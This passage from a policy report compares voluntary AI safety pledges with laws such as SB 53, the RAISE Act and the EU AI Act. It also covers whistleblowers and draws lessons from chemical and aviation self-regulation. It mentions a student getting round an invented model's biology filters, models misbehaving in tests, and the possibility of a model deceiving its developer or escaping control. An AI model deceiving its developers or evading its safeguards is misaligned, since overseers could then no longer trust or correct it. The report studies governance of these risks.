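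A bigger problem is that some incidents never enter the database. If the student who got round Heron's filters had told only Larkfield, and Larkfield had quietly fixed the fault, there would have been no article to collect. There is also no article when a model misbehaves during a private test or a business customer settles a complaint in confidence. The public record of AISI's July incident is so detailed because AISI chose to publish a report.

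Press coverage can also change the count when the underlying risk hasn't changed. If there were 200 serious failures a year, and reporters heard of 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, the database would show that incidents had doubled even though the number of failures stayed the same. Failures at famous companies and in English-speaking countries are also more likely to make the news. These collections are therefore a poor basis for claims that AI is becoming more or less dangerous, but they are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong and for showing a developer that a supposedly new problem has happened before.

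### Bringing inside information out

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter he posted on X had more than 100 million views within days. It credits the letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

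On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, along with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described a reckless culture at the companies, according to Izaguirre's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent staff, who told the council they were focused on safety and that their products were already improving people's lives. Three of the four companies agreed to come only after the speaker's office warned it could subpoena them, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) notes. None of the four companies could give a numerical estimate of the worst-case risk, according to Stan's *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (2026).

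Few whistleblowers in any industry get this much attention, yet little had changed by early December. Congress had not passed a safety law, and the executives' support for a slowdown still depended on their rivals slowing down too. This may be partly because Coxon's best-known claim is a forecast, and many people who have never worked at Anthropic make similar ones. A company can answer a forecast by saying it takes the risk seriously, without admitting or changing anything specific.

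Allegations are harder to rebut when documents support them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also testified in New York, was among those who had refused. Vox then published details from the company's own paperwork. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI had apologised, said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. It was easier for OpenAI to give way because the complaint was narrow, the evidence was in writing and the remedy required little of the company.

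### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, has whistleblower rules written for the frontier AI industry. The European Union instead applies its general 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The Paris Call, in the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, adds a promise by governments.

| | SB 53 | EU law | Paris Call |
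|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees and "other relevant stakeholders" |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of EU law | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
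| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Confidential channels that governments are to offer |
| If the employer retaliates | The employee can sue and may recover legal fees | The employer must prove it had another reason | No remedy stated |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a member of Larkfield's safety team had good reason to think that a failure in Heron's biology filters had created such a risk, she could tell the attorney general, and Larkfield could not lawfully dismiss her for it. If Larkfield had annual revenue above $500 million, it would also have to give her an anonymous internal reporting channel and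 monthly updates on her report.

A Larkfield sales engineer who learned the same thing would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects people who report lawbreaking, but breaking a voluntary commitment is usually not illegal.

SB 53's list of recipients is also short, and leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and the general public. The law would therefore have given little help to Coxon, who worked on training and published his warning on social media, if Anthropic had sacked him for the letter. It also would not clearly cover talking to METR, which one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says is why he lost his job.

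EU law is broader. It protects someone who goes public if they reported to the authorities and no appropriate action followed in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But its protection for an engineer in San Francisco is much less clear, and the leading developers do most of their work in the United States. The Paris Call's promise is also weaker because the US government did not sign it.

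New York City's council is considering a different approach, a bill from its speaker, Julie Menin, that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties that followed from their reports. Menin said that whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard", according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already does something similar for financial misconduct, paying 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A reward could make up for a lost career, and weak claims would earn nothing because they would not lead to a fine. But the bill would not reward someone who reported a broken voluntary commitment, because there would be no fine to share.

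### Influence, money and whose concerns count

Campaigners and researchers have to decide how closely to work with the companies they watch. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, LawZero, the safety research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is among the groups supporting the Paris Call but did not sign it. The French group CeSIA criticised the text.

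Support can get a group included when governments and companies draft the next version. It also lends credibility to a text that may not deserve it, and makes later criticism more awkward. LawZero gives up little independence in this case, because supporting a public declaration involves no contract and no money from the companies. The two groups' different positions probably help too. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on such rivalry to stop watchdogs from becoming too lenient, and here both groups could read the same text.

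Funding is a more serious constraint. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk depend heavily on a few rich donors. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors that included the institute, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which works more on civil rights, gets part of its funding from technology companies.

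A group that refuses money from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led an early investment round in Anthropic, which gets the highest grade in the institute's index. Outside experts decide the grades, so the tie is weak evidence of favouritism, but readers of the index should know about it.

Critics also say that these donors have narrowed the debate. In March 2023, when the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru and three other researchers replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. One answer is that concern about one kind of harm need not crowd out concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI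 do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

That is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle the complaint about money and political attention, which, unlike worry, are in limited supply. The critics also have a point about what governments now ask for, since the Joint Commitment left out the 2023 promises on bias and privacy. Groups such as ISD and AlgorithmWatch fill part of the gap, though their coverage is also limited. In the ISD test, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. An English-only test would have missed this difference, and de la Fuente and colleagues could only infer similar results for every other language.

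## Which promises have become legal duties, and should more of them?

When a company breaks a voluntary commitment, campaigners can embarrass it, but regulators usually can't fine it. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned several of these promises into legal duties with penalties. The new laws are strongest on safety frameworks and incident reports and weaker on outside evaluation. No US state or federal law sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. There is a good case for going further on incident reports, the security of model weights and access for evaluators, because lawmakers can set minimum duties in these areas without settling how to measure every danger. The case for a government veto over releases is harder to judge.

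### Four promises in three places

| Promise | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, and follow it | Yes, and follow it | Companies that sign the code give theirs to the European Commission, and publish a summary where needed |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and within 2 to 15 days under the code |
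| Allow outside evaluation | No, but disclose how far outsiders were involved | No, but disclose how far outsiders were involved | Yes under the code, with exceptions |
| Secure model weights | Describe the company's own practices and follow them | Describe the company's own practices and follow them | Yes, to an adequate level |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
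| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. The EU's stricter duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws.

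Both state laws give the Seoul promise legal force by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, had published a framework that ruled out releasing any model above its hacking threshold without extra safeguards. If Larkfield had then released Heron without those safeguards, the state attorney general could have sued. The arrangement resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no official approves the company's rules first.

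Larkfield could also change those rules, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Several developers have softened their pledges to pause, and these laws would let them do so again.

California and New York impose only a narrow duty to report incidents. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied Heron, Larkfield would not have to tell either state until someone was hurt. The hacking incidents that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 caused no reported injuries, so these laws probably would not have required reports of them unless a model had deceived its own developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

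Both states also exempt the reports from public records laws. New York's new AI office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028, but the groups that collect incident reports will not see the individual cases.

A developer in either state could apparently comply with the rules on outside evaluation by disclosing that it had used almost none. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law's penalties are the same as New York's and that only the state attorney general can enforce them.

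None of this gives outsiders much power. New York's law expressly creates no right for private parties to sue, so a campaign group that found a violation could only ask the attorney general to act.

### How the European code works

The EU's arrangement is the closest thing in AI to co-regulation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice details how to meet these general duties. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups, commented on successive drafts. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

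Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission judges signatories mainly by whether they follow the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Larkfield could therefore refuse to sign, but it would still have to assess Heron's risks.

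The code is more demanding than the state laws in several places. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and go ahead only if the model stays within it. This last requirement is very close to the Seoul promise to stop, although the company still proposes the limit.

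The Commission can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers had been in force for about four months by early December 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It is too early to tell whether the Commission has the staff or the will to use these powers against a large American company.

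The method has the weakness that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about, because the companies know more than anyone else involved. Even so, outsiders could see and criticise each draft of the European code, but not the American testing framework, which officials showed to a few companies in August.

### The American proposals of 2026

Congress has yet to pass a comparable law, but it does not lack proposals. They differ most on who could stop a release.

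| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, within minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official | Independent auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, but only in an emergency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers, with CAISI overseeing the verifiers | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | Nobody directly, though attorneys general could ask a court for an order |
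| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI | CAISI before release, and certified assessors periodically | Nobody but the developer |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | The body itself, before release | No power reported |
| Senator Warner's bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The board, with access at least 45 days before release | No power to block reported, but the board's standards would be enforceable |

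Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", which large developers would have to hire. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these organizations would audit each developer twice a year, and both the audit and the transparency rules would expire after three years. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

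In July the pair turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it is in committee. The bill would require an annual audit from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

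The emergency power is new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office describes how it would work:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
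4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. But these orders are meant for emergencies, and one would probably not have delayed Heron. Heron's hacking score was just over Larkfield's danger line, which was a reason for more testing but hardly a "present or impending" catastrophe of the kind the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to address.

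The bill would also bar officials from restricting a model on these grounds except through this procedure, a limit companies might welcome. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), complained of "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the current voluntary review.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before every major release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the launch, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The public did not learn that Heron had crossed the line. Under this proposal it would have, but Larkfield would still have decided whether to launch.

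In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Khan (2026) points out that a test with a deadline binds a company only if CAISI has the staff to finish it in time. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's, which would let the government block or reverse releases that fail. OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. By September it was backing the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

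Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the industry set up a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test models before release. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them.

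The comparison is useful only if the AI body has the legal backing that makes FINRA work. The law requires most American brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. If an AI standards body without a law behind it expelled Larkfield, the company could still release Heron.

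### The bill that failed on 29 September

On the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, Senator Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have given the new board access to models 45 days before release and required safety plans and incident reports. Companies would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

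Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, refused it. His refusal is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and was working with the Republican majority leader and a Democrat on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

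That last demand may be the real obstacle. OpenAI's blueprint and both House proposals would override state laws on frontier safety to some extent, in return for national rules. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system works. This might happen under the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers a year after it passed to publish a compliant framework. If the override took effect at once, a company could spend most of that year with no legal duty to have one. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

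### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

The record since 2023 offers some support for both claims. Safety frameworks are the best example of a pledge that prepared the way for a legal duty. California made them compulsory 16 months after companies promised them at Seoul. SB 53's opening findings credit the major developers with making the frameworks an industry practice, but add that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's law repeats the point almost word for word. Legislators could argue that the duty was practical, since some companies had kept the promise, and necessary because others had not.

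The pledges may also have limited what the laws require. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts. The law that followed mostly requires companies to write down their practices and follow them. It largely leaves out the part of SB 1047 that companies had not already accepted in some form, though industry opposition could explain this as well as the pledges do.

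The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before AI companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House, so a government can evidently legislate without waiting for a pledge. The companies' safety frameworks helped later, when the drafters of the Act's code of practice needed workable detail.

Most of the evidence that promises delay legislation comes from Washington. More than three years on, Congress has still not replaced the 2023 promises with regulation. After the meeting on 29 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. The accord can easily look like a substitute for a law.

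But the accord probably did not cause the deadlock. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the stalemate on the morning of the 29th, before the signing. Cruz said he objected to the board's powers and the treatment of state laws, not to the companies' promises, and President Trump had long preferred light regulation. This evidence suggests that pledges help legislators who already want a law to write one, and give those who don't want one a respectable reason to wait.

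### Should more of the promises be binding?

The main argument for voluntary rules is that AI changes faster than statutes do. A company can rewrite a test in an afternoon, while Khan notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The 10²⁶ threshold could also become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, because those models would fall outside the rules. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

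Flexibility has a cost, though, since it is also what allowed developers to soften their promises to pause.

A related objection is that nobody has agreed what a safe model is. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, calling the Illinois audit rule "all liability and no standards". OpenAI and Anthropic backed the law, so the industry is divided. The objection is reasonable for audits that must pass or fail a model, because there is no accepted test for loss of control. It is much weaker against a duty to report a theft or publish a test result.

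The strongest argument for turning more promises into legal duties is that voluntary promises leave careful companies at a disadvantage to careless rivals. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. A law can help by penalizing carelessness at every company, but only if the penalty is large enough to deter it.

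If a company gains G by breaking a rule and its chance of being caught is p, a fine of F outweighs the gain only when p × F is greater than G. Suppose Larkfield has revenue of $10 billion a year and would gain $20 million by launching Heron a month early with its tests unfinished. If its chance of being caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

| Law or bill | Largest fine for Larkfield | Enough to outweigh the gain? |
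|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | No, even if Larkfield was certain to be caught |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | No, even if Larkfield was certain to be caught |
| EU | $300 million | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day per violation | Only if one violation lasted more than 200 days |

A company that breaks the law risks a fine, and a lawsuit can also frighten its customers and investors. Many companies obey laws they could afford to break. But the state penalties look too small to change a decision about a major launch. Raising the chance of being caught would help as much as raising the fine, which is another reason to let outsiders check whether companies comply.

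Rules can also favour the companies that can best afford to comply. Khan describes pre-release audits and tests as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it approaches the frontier. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

These arguments support different answers for different promises. Incident reporting is the easiest to strengthen, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is, and a company that stays silent about a fault leaves other developers exposed to it. California and New York could drop the requirement that someone be hurt, as the FRONTIER Act would, and share anonymised details more quickly.

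The state laws also don't do enough to secure model weights, because a company can now comply by describing weak defences honestly and keeping to them. The harm from a stolen model would fall mostly on people outside the company, and security engineers already know how to write minimum standards for access controls and insider threats. Of the promises companies made to the White House, they scored worst on weight security.

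A law could guarantee access for outside evaluators and leave the methods to them, since they can update methods faster than a legislature can. It would also need to protect their independence. The FRONTIER Act would forbid financial ties between auditor and developer beyond the fee, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. But the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests changing that arrangement. Khan raises the simpler option of having the government run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

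A power to block releases is the most difficult case. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that without one, outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless other measures back them up. But officials using that power would be making expensive decisions based on tests that still miss real dangers and raise false alarms. A needless delay costs a developer some weeks of sales and may keep a useful model from people who need it, while a dangerous model with open weights can't be recalled once it is released. For now, a temporary power that officials must justify to a court is easier to defend than a licence for every release, although it would have made no difference to Heron unless the threshold for using it were lower than imminent catastrophe.

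## Has this kind of cooperation made other industries safer?

Cooperation of this kind has sometimes made other industries safer, but the evidence is weaker than the programmes' reputations suggest. US chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety programme probably had fewer serious accidents for some years, but they did not cut pollution faster than other companies and may have cut it more slowly. Airlines and nuclear plants became much safer while companies and regulators worked closely together, but almost every company in those two industries took part, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. In all three industries, companies did the voluntary work under a regulator with the power to punish them.

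### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and from 1990 it required every member to take part.

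Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company scored its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

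Campaigners soon tested whether members were as open as they had promised. In 1992 a public interest group called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about their policies (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

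### No sign of less pollution

The companies that joined were different to begin with, so comparing their pollution with everyone else's isn't enough to show whether membership reduced it. King and Lenox found that members were larger and better known, and polluted more than other companies of their size and type. They may have joined partly because they had more to gain from looking responsible.

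King and Lenox dealt with some of these differences by comparing each plant with similar plants. They used official records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and calculated each plant's toxic emissions as

E = Σ w × e

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is a weight for how dangerous the chemical is. The weight is one divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated E*, the emissions they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business that year. If E − E* is positive, the plant is dirtier than its peers, and if the gap shrinks from one year to the next, the plant is catching up.

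On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members in one of the study's two main models. The other model controlled for fixed differences between companies and showed no significant effect. It is the fairer comparison but a weak test, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care made pollution worse, and more confident that it had not helped.

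After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that had not joined. Members could easily have believed the programme was working, because emissions across the industry, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period and most companies could point to real progress.

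Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, handled the differences between companies in another way, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies join as a whole, so a plant can become a member for reasons unrelated to that plant. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The Louisiana plant's later record is then better evidence of the programme's effect, because it is less affected by Dow's reasons for joining. This works only if the clean-up in New Jersey doesn't also make it easier to cut pollution in Louisiana.

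They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Members' pollution was not necessarily rising in absolute terms, because pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The difference equals roughly four years of that normal progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used somewhat different data and found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. Neither the two studies nor the draft found a benefit.

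### Fewer accidents, at least at first

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. They followed 2,963 plants over the same years and counted the accidents that employers had to report by law, which were those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

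Members actually had more of these accidents than non-members. The programme looks good only after an adjustment for the kind of company that joined, and the benefit depends heavily on how the researchers made it. The table combines the published estimates with figures from the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Members | Comparison | Difference |
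|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents, unadjusted | 1.59 | 1.12 (non-members) | +0.47 |
| All serious accidents, main model | 1.32 | 4.31 (members, had they not joined) | −2.99 |
| Chemical process accidents and those involving breaches of the programme's codes, main model | 0.95 | 6.70 (members, had they not joined) | −5.75 |
| All serious accidents, matching similar plants | Not given | Not given | −0.66 |

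The main model implies that membership prevented 69% of serious accidents. This figure is doubtful because the model also estimates that, without the programme, there would have been more accidents of the kind in the third row than in the second (6.70 against 4.31). That is impossible, since the third row is a subset of the second. The two estimates come from separate calculations based on only 304 accidents in total, and in the slides both are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. The matching estimate of 0.66 is more believable, and would mean that members had roughly 30% fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise, which is still a large benefit.

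The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

Members could have had fewer accidents without polluting less, because companies had very different incentives for the two. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, stop production and raise its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can often prevent one by giving safety more attention, and Responsible Care made them do so. Plants had to audit their own safety, chief executives had to sign the reports, and at quarterly meetings the heads of leading companies pressed those who lagged behind. Cutting pollution usually meant buying new equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, releasing less of them would not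 necessarily save a company money.

For AI companies, repairing a fault that exposes customers' accounts is like preventing an explosion, while delaying a major launch is more like buying the new equipment. The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that voluntary cooperation will more readily lead companies to repair faults than to delay launches.

### Outside certification made no clear difference

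Critics had long said that Responsible Care lacked independent checks. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified by an outside firm every three years. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised something similar, so the results matter for AI.

The results are disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared plants owned by members of the voluntary program with plants owned by non-members, before and after third-party certification was introduced. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents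 at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. Emissions are much easier to measure, so the emissions finding is harder to dismiss.

The most likely reason is that the certifiers checked a company's management system, meaning its plans, procedures and reviews. A company can have excellent procedures and still release as much toluene as before. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured the pollution itself.

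### Aviation and the 83% figure

Supporters of voluntary cooperation often cite American aviation. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* recounts that in January 1997 the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a group to coordinate their safety work. That group led to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which companies and unions work with the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). CAST studies accidents and flight data, identifies the causes that put the most lives at risk, and agrees on remedies that airlines adopt voluntarily.

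Airlines' cooperation is not entirely voluntary. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may monitor an airline more closely if it hasn't.

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures this risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25, whatever the size of the plane. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total for those 23 years at 13.9, from 65 accidents, or an average of 0.6 a year. A single crash with no survivors therefore adds more than a year and a half of average risk.

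With numbers this small, the choice of years matters. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* records one death in 1998, 531 in 2001 (including people aboard the planes hijacked on 11 September) and three in 2008. Comparing only 1998 with 2008 would suggest that deaths tripled. Totals over longer periods are more reliable, and they show a real improvement. Deaths fell by 89%, from 796 in the five years to 1998 to 90 in the five years to 2008.

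It is unclear how much of the 83% was due to CAST. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, credits it to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and these causes overlap. For example, one of CAST's main early remedies was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 2000 the FAA made that equipment compulsory for most airliners, so no one can cleanly divide the lives it saved between the voluntary programme and the rule.

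Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. Flight Safety Foundation figures put the worldwide risk at one in 1.3 million for 1988 to 1997 and one in 2.7 million for the next ten years. If the American risk would have halved anyway, that halving accounts for 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving 33 for CAST and other new factors. This is a rough estimate, because similar cooperation elsewhere probably contributed to the worldwide trend.

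### Reporting mistakes without fear of punishment

Aviation's confidential reporting system is older than CAST. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

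The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

NHTSA says that voluntary reporting has contributed significantly to airline safety, partly by improving training and maintenance. That is plausible, but the number of reports can't prove it, since reports may rise because people trust the system more rather than because flying has become more dangerous.

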